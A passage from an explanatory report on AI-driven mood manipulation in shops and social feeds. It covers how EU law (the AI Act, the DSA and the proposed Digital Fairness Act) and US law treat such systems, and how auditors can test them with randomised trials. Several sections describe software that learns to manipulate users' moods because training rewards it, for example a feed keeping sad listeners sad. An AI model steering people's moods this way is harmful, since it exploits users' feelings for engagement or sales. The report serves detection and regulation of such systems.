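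4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on these conditions in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that authorities must assess each case individually.

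The first condition excludes a lot of mood-setting. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations. Software that picks songs by predicting how shoppers will react qualifies, but a fixed playlist does not, even if the manager chose it to influence customers' moods.

Mood steering can count as a manipulative technique. The Commission's examples include software that uses background sound or images to alter people's mood, for instance by making them more anxious. The Commission also interprets "subliminal" broadly, to include both stimuli too brief or quiet to notice and influence that works without people knowing how it affects their decisions. If software had chosen the music that Milliman's shoppers barely noticed, a lawyer could argue that it was subliminal. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist,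 so openness isn't a complete defence.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission accepts that software can learn manipulative techniques on its own, for example when training rewards them. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. In practice, this is close to a test of whether the provider was careless.

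A change of mood alone doesn't meet the third condition, because the system also has to distort what people do. The Commission wants evidence of a substantial impact on the average member of the targeted group. A feed that made a million people miserable without changing any of their decisions would fall outside the ban. A regulator could argue that staying on the feed is a decision, but would then have to show that the feed had appreciably impaired people's ability to make it.

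Most mood-setting does not meet the last condition, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief, reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often. The harm must also be significant for each person, so a chain whose music cost each of its millions of customers 10 cents would not meet the condition. Repeated harm to the same person is more likely to count, since the Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up.

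The guidelines include an example close to ordinary mood steering, in which an online music platform infers its users' emotions and recommends songs that match their moods, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers this unlikely to cause significant harm, because users are just listening to music and the platform doesn't lead them into depression or anxiety.

This example covers only platforms that limit depressing songs. It doesn't protect a service whose software has learned that sad listeners stay longer and therefore keeps them sad. But that service wouldn't automatically be illegal, because a regulator would still have to show that the songs impaired people's ability to decide something and that significant harm was likely to follow.

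The Commission considers it manipulation to secretly read shoppers' emotions and offer them expensive products when they are most likely to buy, but buying one overpriced pair of shoes is probably not a significant harm. An app that uses unsettling sounds to make people anxious and then sells them loans they can't repay would be a clear violation.

The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For small companies, it is the lower of the two. A high threshold for applying the bans makes sense with penalties this large, as long as other laws deal with smaller harms.

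Authorities have had little chance to test these conditions, because the rules on enforcing them began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Most of the member states consulted for the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published that May, saw no need to change the list of bans and said they had almost no practical experience with it. Several organisations and individuals had asked about addictive design, and the Commission answered that the bans already cover the most harmful forms but promised to monitor the issue.

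### When the target is vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The system must still distort behaviour and make significant harm reasonably likely, but the ban does not require proof that it impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that some of these people, such as children, may already be less able to make one. Its examples include a game that uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to keep children playing compulsively, and emotion-reading software that persuades people with mental disabilities to buy products sold with unrealistic promises.

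A bad mood doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b). The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, although it accepts that temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation. A gambling app that targets lonely users would not break Article 5(1)(b) unless it also exploited something else, such as their age. Article 5(1)(a) could still apply if all its conditions were met. This gap is awkward because software that tracks moods is particularly good at finding moments of temporary weakness.

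### Software that reads emotions

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or heartbeats. These rules apply even if the operator never tries to change anyone's mood.

| Where | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools | Ban on inferring emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
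| Elsewhere | Operators must tell people that the system is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Elsewhere | Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as managing risks, testing accuracy and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The ban for workplaces and schools has no exception for consent. An office that inferred stress from workers' heart rates to choose the lighting would be illegal even if every worker agreed, unless it had a genuine medical or safety purpose. This is strict, but it is doubtful that employees can consent freely anyway.

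The duty to inform people is much weaker. The AI Act requires operators to say that the system is running, but not how they use the results. Data protection law partly fills this gap, since it generally requires anyone who collects personal data to explain why. The Commission published non-binding guidance on the duty to inform less than two weeks before that duty took effect, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

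Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the affected areas and mentions a grace period for systems already in use. Until December 2027, a shop can therefore use an inaccurate emotion detector on customers without breaking the AI Act's accuracy rules, as long as it tells them.

None of these three rules applies to a platform that infers moods from what people type or which songs they skip, because neither is biometric data. The distinction has little to do with how much a system reveals, since a language model that processes someone's messages may reveal more about their mood than a camera that records them scowling. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to other settings, particularly migration control, but the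 Commission found no evidence yet that the high-risk rules would be insufficient.

### What platforms owe their users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms whether or not they use AI. Three sets of duties matter for mood:

- Design: platforms may not build interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions (Article 25).
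- Recommendations: platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations (Article 27). Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling users (Article 38).
- Systemic risk: very large platforms must assess serious risks from their services, including to users' mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, such as adapting their algorithms (Articles 34 and 35).

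The design rule may not do much about feeds that make people angry. It clearly applies to misleading buttons and menus, but the order of posts isn't obviously part of an interface. The rule also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. The duty to offer a feed without profiling helps only users who switch to it.

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is more promising, because a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was manipulated. But it applies only to serious risks, and the platform has some freedom to choose its remedy. A slight rise in the average user's anger might not be serious, whereas severe distress in 1% of users could be.

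The Commission has started to use the DSA against designs that keep people scrolling. Beijing Business Today's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against a short-video platform over endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that proving manipulation takes years, while the harm continues and companies add new features. It counts four investigations of TikTok since 2024. In one of them, however, TikTok withdrew a scheme that paid users for screen time soon after the Commission began to investigate it.

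### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law already bans unfair commercial practices, both in shops and online. It can apply to much smaller harms than the AI Act because it does not require significant harm. For most practices, the main questions are whether the trader fell short of professional standards and whether the practice is likely to make the average consumer make a commercial decision they otherwise would not.

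On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the main directive on such practices with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the regulation would cover offline trade too, despite its name, and would state explicitly that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. A regulator could then object to a feed that manipulates people into staying, even if they never buy anything.

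The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the proposal article by article. The parts most relevant to mood are:

- Manipulative interfaces: a ban for every trader with an online interface, not only platforms, and a list of designs that are always illegal (Article 10).
- Advertising: a ban on targeting based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the person is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health information (Article 12).
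- Prices: a ban on personalised prices that are likely to harm people whom the trader knows, with reasonable certainty, to be minors or vulnerable (Article 13).
- Fines: up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission handles itself.

Inferring that someone is depressed would probably involve health data, which an advertiser couldn't use for targeting, but inferring that someone is a bit gloomy on a Monday might not involve health data. According to the same blog, the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal left it out.

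Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. It also covers AI systems that simulate relationships to keep people talking. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

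For adults, companies would mainly have to provide a way to switch these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that this leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. Her employer, the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), had asked in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) for such features to be off by default, and for addictive design to be presumed unfair if it uses emotional profiling. The Commission considered having the features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and users' experience.

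The Commission has a point, since many people like autoplay and would be annoyed to lose it. But people who like such features can switch them on, and those who struggle to stop scrolling may be the least likely to look for a way to switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal also reports that 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred having to opt in. Those people already favoured action, so the figure doesn't show what most users want.

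Sibony and colleagues welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the test is too narrow, because the circumstances have to be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Recent bereavement might qualify, but a lonely evening probably wouldn't, even though it could make a gambling offer more tempting.

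Sibony and colleagues also criticise the Commission's power to update the list of banned practices because it covers only digital practices. If shops found a new way to manipulate customers with scent, the Commission couldn't add it without new legislation.

*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports the proposal. According to Beijing Business Today, the Commission estimates that the rules would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their lost time, and cost companies €678 million a year. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text and may change it. Under the current draft, the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

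### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5 of the AI Act. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Slow music in a shop would almost certainly be legal under both tests, since it makes no false claim and any injury is small. A company that secretly kept users distressed to sell them things would be more likely to violate Section 5.

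Rules on feeds must also respect the constitutional right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression in at least some cases. It left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, as a pure engagement ranking roughly does.

Private lawsuits have recently put more pressure on platforms. In March 2026, according to Beijing Business Today, a Los Angeles court ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million over psychological harm to a woman who had used social media heavily since childhood. She sued over the platforms' design, not particular posts. Her lawyers presented an internal Meta document from 2015 about exploiting teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them.

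### One shop and one feed

Suppose a clothes shop in France uses cameras to estimate customers' moods, and software picks music to relax them because relaxed customers buy more. Suppose also that a social platform with 60 million users in the EU ranks posts by how likely it predicts they are to get a reply, and its own data show that this makes many people angry. The table shows how the European rules would probably apply to each case.

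| Rule | The shop | The feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation | Legal, since significant harm is unlikely | Legal, unless it distorts some users' decisions in a way likely to cause them significant harm |
| AI Act: emotion recognition | Must tell customers; may not infer staff's emotions | Does not apply, because clicks and replies aren't biometric |
| Digital Services Act | Does not apply | Must explain its ranking, offer a feed without profiling, and reduce serious risks to mental wellbeing |
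| Current consumer law | Unfair if the music falls short of professional standards and is likely to change what the average customer buys | Possibly unfair, if it manipulates people into staying |
| Digital Fairness Act, if passed as proposed | Much the same for the music | Also an off switch for features such as endless scrolling |

The shop's cameras are a bigger legal problem than its music. Employees walk through the same rooms as customers, so the shop has to make sure the software doesn't analyse employees' faces, and it also has to comply with data protection law. A consumer authority that objected to the music would need evidence that it was likely to change what customers buy, and the trial in 140 Dutch stores suggests such evidence may be hard to find. If the shop replaced the whole system with a fixed playlist of slow songs, the AI Act would no longer apply, even if customers relaxed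 and spent just as much.

The most important fact about the feed is that the platform knows its ranking makes people angry. It can't credibly leave this out of its risk assessment. An obvious remedy would be to give replies less weight in the ranking, as X says it has done. The platform could argue that anger about a few posts isn't a serious risk to mental wellbeing, and cite the seven-week experiment on X, which found no significant fall in users' average wellbeing. The Commission could answer that an average shows little about the users who react worst, and ask the platform for those users' results.

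## How to audit a system for mood manipulation

An audit of a mood-steering system has to find out whether the system changes how people feel, whether the change affects their decisions, and whether it works by hiding something or misleading people. An outside auditor can take seven steps:

1. Establish the system's objective from documents, code and logs.
2. Choose a baseline.
3. Measure the mood people feel as well as the mood they express.
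4. Assign people, places or days to the system or the baseline at random.
5. Look for effects on decisions.
6. Find out who reacts most strongly.
7. Tell some people what the system does, and see whether the effects survive.

The auditor should publish the plan before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could choose a baseline or outcome that makes the same system look harmless or sinister.

### Finding out what the system is for

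A company's own description of its system is weak evidence of what the system optimises for. An auditor can learn more from the number the software learns to maximise, which is in the code, and the number managers use to decide which version to keep, which is in the records of past trials. The two can differ, since engineers may train a feed to predict replies while managers reject any version that makes people open the app less often. Internal messages can also show that a company is using mood as a means, for example if the code rewards only sales but a manager has written that relaxed shoppers spend more.

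Very large platforms in the EU have to publish some of this material. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free library of platforms' yearly risk assessments and audit reports. An auditor can connect the library to an AI assistant, which finds relevant passages and gives their page numbers. But platforms write the risk assessments themselves and pay the firms that audit them, so if a report never mentions anger, it may be because nobody looked for it.

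### Choosing a baseline

The best baseline is usually something the operator could realistically do instead. For a shop, that might be a random playlist from the same catalogue. Silence is a useful second baseline because it shows the effect of having any music at all.

What an audit of a feed can show depends on the baseline. Comparing the feed with a chronological one shows the effect of ranking beyond that of the user's choice of accounts. Comparing it with a feed ranked by what users say they want, like the one Milli and colleagues built, shows whether the same posts could have been put in a gentler order. Comparing it with last month's version of the ranking shows only the effect of the latest change.

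Very large platforms in the EU must offer a feed without profiling, which auditors can use as a baseline. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), platforms should present this feed on equal terms with the profiled one and stop profiling users while it is on. In an experiment where each person tries both feeds, someone who switches back after a month on the unprofiled feed may therefore get a ranking based on month-old data, so half the participants should start with each feed.

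### Measuring felt and expressed mood

Steering can change what people express without changing what they feel, so an audit needs people's own reports of their feelings, ideally from a random sample at random times. Piccardi and colleagues put surveys on emotions in people's X feeds, and the typical participant answered about ten of them over ten days.

In-feed surveys miss people who have closed the app, some of whom may have left because it upset them. Sending questions to participants' phones a few hours later would reach some of these people. Repeated questions can make people pay more attention to their feelings, so one group should answer only at the end.

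Expressed mood is still worth measuring separately, as Milli and colleagues did, because it is what other people can catch.

Each extra outcome tested adds another chance of a false positive. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes. If a system had no effect on any of 26 independent outcomes, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. They corrected for this, but an auditor should also name one main outcome in advance.

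### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor randomly assigns n people to the system and n to the baseline, and measures mood in standard deviations. The required n follows from three facts:

- The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n).
- A result is significant at the 5% level if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
- To have an 80% chance of passing that line, the true effect d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

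So d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and therefore

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.02 requires about 39,000. University researchers can recruit the smaller sample themselves but usually need a platform's help with the larger one.

Measuring everyone's mood beforehand reduces the number of people an auditor needs. If r is the correlation between a person's mood before and after, the required number is multiplied by (1 − r²), so an r of 0.6 reduces 390 people to about 250. Piccardi and colleagues ran pilot studies to decide how many people they needed, and had to allow for people leaving. Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished.

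A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a system has no effect on mood. With 390 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero is still compatible with a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The auditor should report the largest effect that is compatible with the data.

### When the control group catches the mood

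If a platform runs an experiment that makes half its users gloomier, their gloomy posts also reach the control group. That group's mood falls too, so the experiment underestimates the system's effect.

Suppose people's moods move by a quarter of any change in their friends' average mood, and the system directly raises mood by 0.20 standard deviations. If everyone had the system, the total effect would be 0.20 / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.27. If a random half of users had it, contagion would raise both groups equally, and the measured difference between them would be only 0.20.

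Randomising whole clusters, such as towns, universities or groups of friends, keeps most contagion within one condition. If 80% of each person's friends are in the same cluster, the measured difference in this example rises to 0.25. It stays below 0.27 because the other 20% still spread moods between clusters.

The cost is a much larger sample. People in the same cluster share weather, news and football results, so each extra person adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

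1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in mood that lies between clusters. With 100 people per cluster and ρ at 0.05, the factor is about 6. Detecting an effect of 0.2 then takes about 2,300 people per group, and an effect of 0.02 takes about 234,000. Adding people to existing clusters soon stops helping. With ρ at 0.05, even an enormous cluster is worth no more than 20 independent people, so an effect of 0.2 needs at least 20 clusters per group.

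Shops are natural clusters, and an auditor can test each one repeatedly by switching its music back and forth. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) studies trials in which a company gives one unit, such as a store, a random sequence of treatments over time. This compares the store with itself, so a busy location doesn't distort the result. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) reports that balancing the sequences across many units gave much more accurate estimates on real e-commerce data than using unbalanced sequences.

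The main problem with switching is carryover, which *Simultaneous Temporal Experiments* treats as the distinguishing feature of experiments over time. Yesterday's music may still affect today's sales, for example because customers who bought extra coffee yesterday don't need any today.

### Decisions, vulnerable people and disclosure

A mood change is more serious if it leads people to do something they otherwise wouldn't. The auditor should therefore record purchases, time spent or posts shared, then ask people later whether they regret them.

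If a feed lowers the mood of only 1% of users, by two standard deviations, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that takes 39,000 people per group. But if moods normally follow a bell curve, the share of users more than two standard deviations below the usual average rises from about 2.3% to 2.8%. Counting the people who feel this terrible is morally the better test, and in this case it takes only about 17,000 people per group.

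Auditors need fewer participants if they specifically recruit people who may be vulnerable. If an auditor suspects that a feed harms people with depression by half a standard deviation, 63 of them in each group are enough. A general sample in which 1% of people have depression would need 6,300 per group to include that many. However, the auditor has to choose the vulnerable groups in advance, because a search through 20 subgroups will usually find one that seems to be harmed, even if the feed harms none of them.

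The last step is to disclose the system's purpose to a random half of the participants in each condition and compare how much the system changes decisions with and without the disclosure. Disclosure can annoy people, so the control group needs a similar notice. If the system still changes decisions after disclosure, whether it is manipulative depends on whether participants regret those decisions.

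### Ways of testing a feed

Browser extensions let outsiders run experiments on real feeds without the platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain that the extension intercepts posts on their way to the browser, scores them, reorders them and adds survey questions. The method has several blind spots:

- It works on websites, not phone apps. Participants in the X experiment had to use X only in a browser.
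- It can reorder only the posts that the platform has already selected. If the platform selected them for engagement, even the mildest may be fairly provocative.
- It changes individual feeds, so it can't randomise whole communities or show how writers would adapt.
- It can slow the feed down. In the X experiment, the first load took about three seconds longer, so the control group had the same delay.

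Automated test accounts show how a feed responds to a particular kind of behaviour. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set up more than 100 on TikTok and programmed one to linger on sad videos. After about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that the accounts didn't behave like real people, who have varied interests. That is a good reason not to treat 93% as typical, but the test did show how far the feed could narrow when an account lingered on sad videos. Because test accounts have no feelings, they can't show how a feed affects its users' moods.

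Data donation fills part of that gap. Volunteers download their own history from a platform, which European data protection law entitles them to do, and pass it to researchers along with answers about their mood. The history can include what they saw on their phones. But volunteers differ from typical users, and platforms may leave out posts that users scrolled past. Feeds also aren't assigned at random, so if sad people have sad feeds, the feeds may have made them sad, or the platform may have shown them sad posts because they were already sad.

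Platforms can run the best experiments because they can change phone apps, reach millions of people and randomise whole networks of friends. They also control what outsiders learn. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's 2020 election studies, called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues reported that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during those studies to reduce misinformation, so the comparison didn't use its usual ranked feed.

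No single method is enough to audit a feed. Test accounts are a cheap way to identify what to look for, a browser extension can test whether it changes people's feelings, and the platform's own trials can show whether the result holds for millions of users.

### Researchers' right to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. They can ask the platform directly for public data under Article 40(12), or they can apply under Article 40(4) to a national regulator, which can require the platform to hand over internal data. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, this internal data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. An audit of mood needs these records most. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) lists effects on mental health among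 the risks that researchers may study.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for most of the largest platforms, lists strict conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk. A journalist or a commercial auditor therefore can't apply alone. The law doesn't cover a supermarket chain's music at all.

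Access to public data has existed since 2023 but worked badly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that differs from what users see. Some platforms refuse requests, arguing that the research isn't only about systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission has fined X for breaking the Act. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researchers' access to data and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

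Access to internal data has barely begun. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The regulator has 80 working days to check an application and formulate a request to the platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. For applications received by 19 May, that period had ended by early to mid-September. But the researcher Katrin Weller said in a conference talk on 16 September that regulators had not yet approved any, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Regulators first send applications back for several rounds of changes, which may explain why the deadline has had so little effect.

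Researchers also have to specify data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that people without inside knowledge may not be able to say precisely what they need. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Weller found these superficial so far. A good request for data on mood would cover the results of trials the platform has already run. Researchers could ask, for example, for the results of every ranking trial in the past two years that included a survey of users' feelings, both for the average user and for those who reacted worst. The platform would not have to collect anything new or identify anyone.

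Regulators have more power than researchers. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the largest platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators, and that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list. An auditor working for the Commission could therefore skip most of this queue.

### Telling a planned effect from a learned one

An effect on mood is planned if someone chose it as a target, and learned if the software came to produce it because doing so increased reward. The auditor may be able to tell which it is from documents. If not, the auditor can train altered copies of the system and compare them with the original.

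The first copy gets no mood signals, such as camera readings, mood labels or songs' valence scores. The second has all the signals but a different reward, for example customers' ratings of the music instead of sales. Suppose the original system lowers shoppers' arousal by 0.30 standard deviations compared with a random playlist:

| Copy | Effect on arousal | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.30 | |
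| No mood signals | −0.26 | The system barely needs them, and probably uses tempo or time of day instead |
| Rewarded for ratings, not sales | −0.04 | It calms people because calm shoppers bring in more sales |

In this example, the effect is learned. If it had disappeared without the mood signals, the system would have been using estimates of mood to steer, and the auditor would next need to find out who supplied them and why. If it had persisted after both changes, the likely cause would be something outside the training, such as a rule that bans fast songs or a catalogue full of ballads.

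Training involves chance, so the auditor needs several copies of each kind. Comparing the songs they choose is an easy first check, and only copies that choose differently need a trial with real shoppers. The auditor also has to check how managers choose between versions, because if they keep whichever sells most, they may have selected an effect that no single training run would reproduce.

### A supermarket chain from start to finish

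Suppose a consumer authority wants to know whether the music in a chain of 60 supermarkets manipulates customers. Software chooses the songs, and the chain has to cooperate.

**Objective.** The auditor reads the contract with the music supplier, the code and the logs, and finds that the software maximises sales per customer. It doesn't measure mood, but the supplier's brochure promises "relaxed shoppers who spend more", which the auditor can test. The University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023) presents a similar theory, based on experiments in a Swedish chain covering about 150,000 shopping trips. Music raised spending by more than 10% from Monday to Thursday but not at weekends. The researchers attribute this to pleasant music lifting tired shoppers' mood, so that they examine their purchases less closely.

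Each store spends each day in one of three conditions: the system's choices, random songs from the same catalogue, or no music. A computer draws up a separate random schedule for each store, so a heatwave or holiday affects all three conditions alike. Because of the Swedish result, each store's schedule gives every condition the same number of weekdays and the same number of weekend days. The trial lasts 12 weeks. For the last six, 30 randomly chosen stores keep a sign at the entrance saying "Software chooses our music to increase what you spend." The sign stays up the whole time because customers who have read it will still remember it the next day.

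Employees may not follow the audit's music schedule. *Effects of employees' opportunities to influence in-store music on sales* (Daunfeldt, Moradi and colleagues, 2021) reports a 56-week experiment in which sales fell by 6% when staff could influence the music, and staff often changed songs. The auditor therefore locks the players and records what each store plays. Staff also answer questions about their mood at the end of each shift, because they hear the music for longest. The music may benefit them, since VU Amsterdam's summary of research on music in shops reports that slow music improved mood at work and helped staff concentrate during long shifts.

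Suppose till records show that a store's daily sales typically vary by 10% around the norm for that store and weekday. Without signs, the trial provides 1,260 store-days in each condition, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10% × √(15.7 / 1,260), or about 1.1%. This is far more precise than giving each store a single kind of music. In the Dutch trial of 140 beauty stores by Krywuczky and colleagues, the standard error on weekly turnover was 17 units, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 48 units or more, roughly a fifth of weekly turnover at a store outside the busiest category.

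Carryover could exaggerate the result. If customers buy more on a day with the system's music and less on their next visit, the daily figures show a gain even though total spending hasn't changed. Loyalty-card records let the auditor check what the same households spent over the following two weeks.

**Mood.** Interviewers ask randomly chosen customers at the exit how pleasant and how energetic they feel, from 0 to 10, before mentioning music. People in the same store on the same day tend to feel alike, which increases the number of interviews needed. With ten interviews per store-day and ρ at 0.05, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 570 interviews in each condition, compared with 390 if customers' moods were independent. Observers wearing headphones to block out the music rate the same customers' expressions. The interviewers also count refusals, because customers in a bad mood may be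 less willing to stop.

**Decisions and vulnerable customers.** The interviewers then ask customers why they think the store plays this music. If nearly everyone answers "to make us buy more", the music's purpose is hardly hidden. A week later, the auditor shows customers their receipts and asks what they wish they hadn't bought. About 680 people per condition are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who regret a purchase. Before the trial, the auditor names two groups to examine separately: people shopping after 6 p.m. on weekdays, who may be tired, and people who say they are struggling to pay their bills.

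The published plan defines in advance what will count as manipulation of mood. The system's music must raise spending compared with random songs and change how customers feel. In addition, either the sign must remove at least half of the extra spending, which would show that the influence depends on being hidden, or regret must rise, which would suggest that the mood misled people about what they wanted.

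| Result, compared with random songs | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Customers feel better and spend the same | Pleasant music, not manipulation |
| They feel different and spend more, but the sign changes nothing and regret doesn't rise | No manipulation shown, though the chain has no reason to take the sign down |
| They feel different and spend more, and the sign removes most of the increase | Manipulation, which a permanent sign could largely cure |
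| They feel different, spend more and regret more, even with the sign | Manipulation that disclosure doesn't cure, so the chain should change what the software maximises |
| They spend more but feel the same | Not manipulation of mood, though it may be another kind of hidden influence |

Suppose spending rises by 3.0% without the sign (95% interval 2.2% to 3.8%) and by 0.4% with it (−0.9% to 1.8%). The sign then removes 2.6 percentage points of the increase, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 4.2. If customers also felt calmer by 0.25 standard deviations, the result matches the third row of the table. Without the sign, the system earns the chain about 90 cents extra on a €30 basket, and customers would not have spent most of that if they had known what the music was for.

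A smaller effect would be harder to judge. If the system raised spending by only 1%, the auditor might detect the increase but couldn't tell whether the sign removed it, because the trial can reliably detect only changes of at least about 2.2 points in the effect. The auditor would have to run the signs for longer or rely on regret.

Without the chain's cooperation, an auditor could still record the music in several stores and interview shoppers outside. But the software responds to sales, so it may play slow songs because the store is quiet. The auditor would need to control the playlist to tell whether the music was affecting customers or only responding to what they did.
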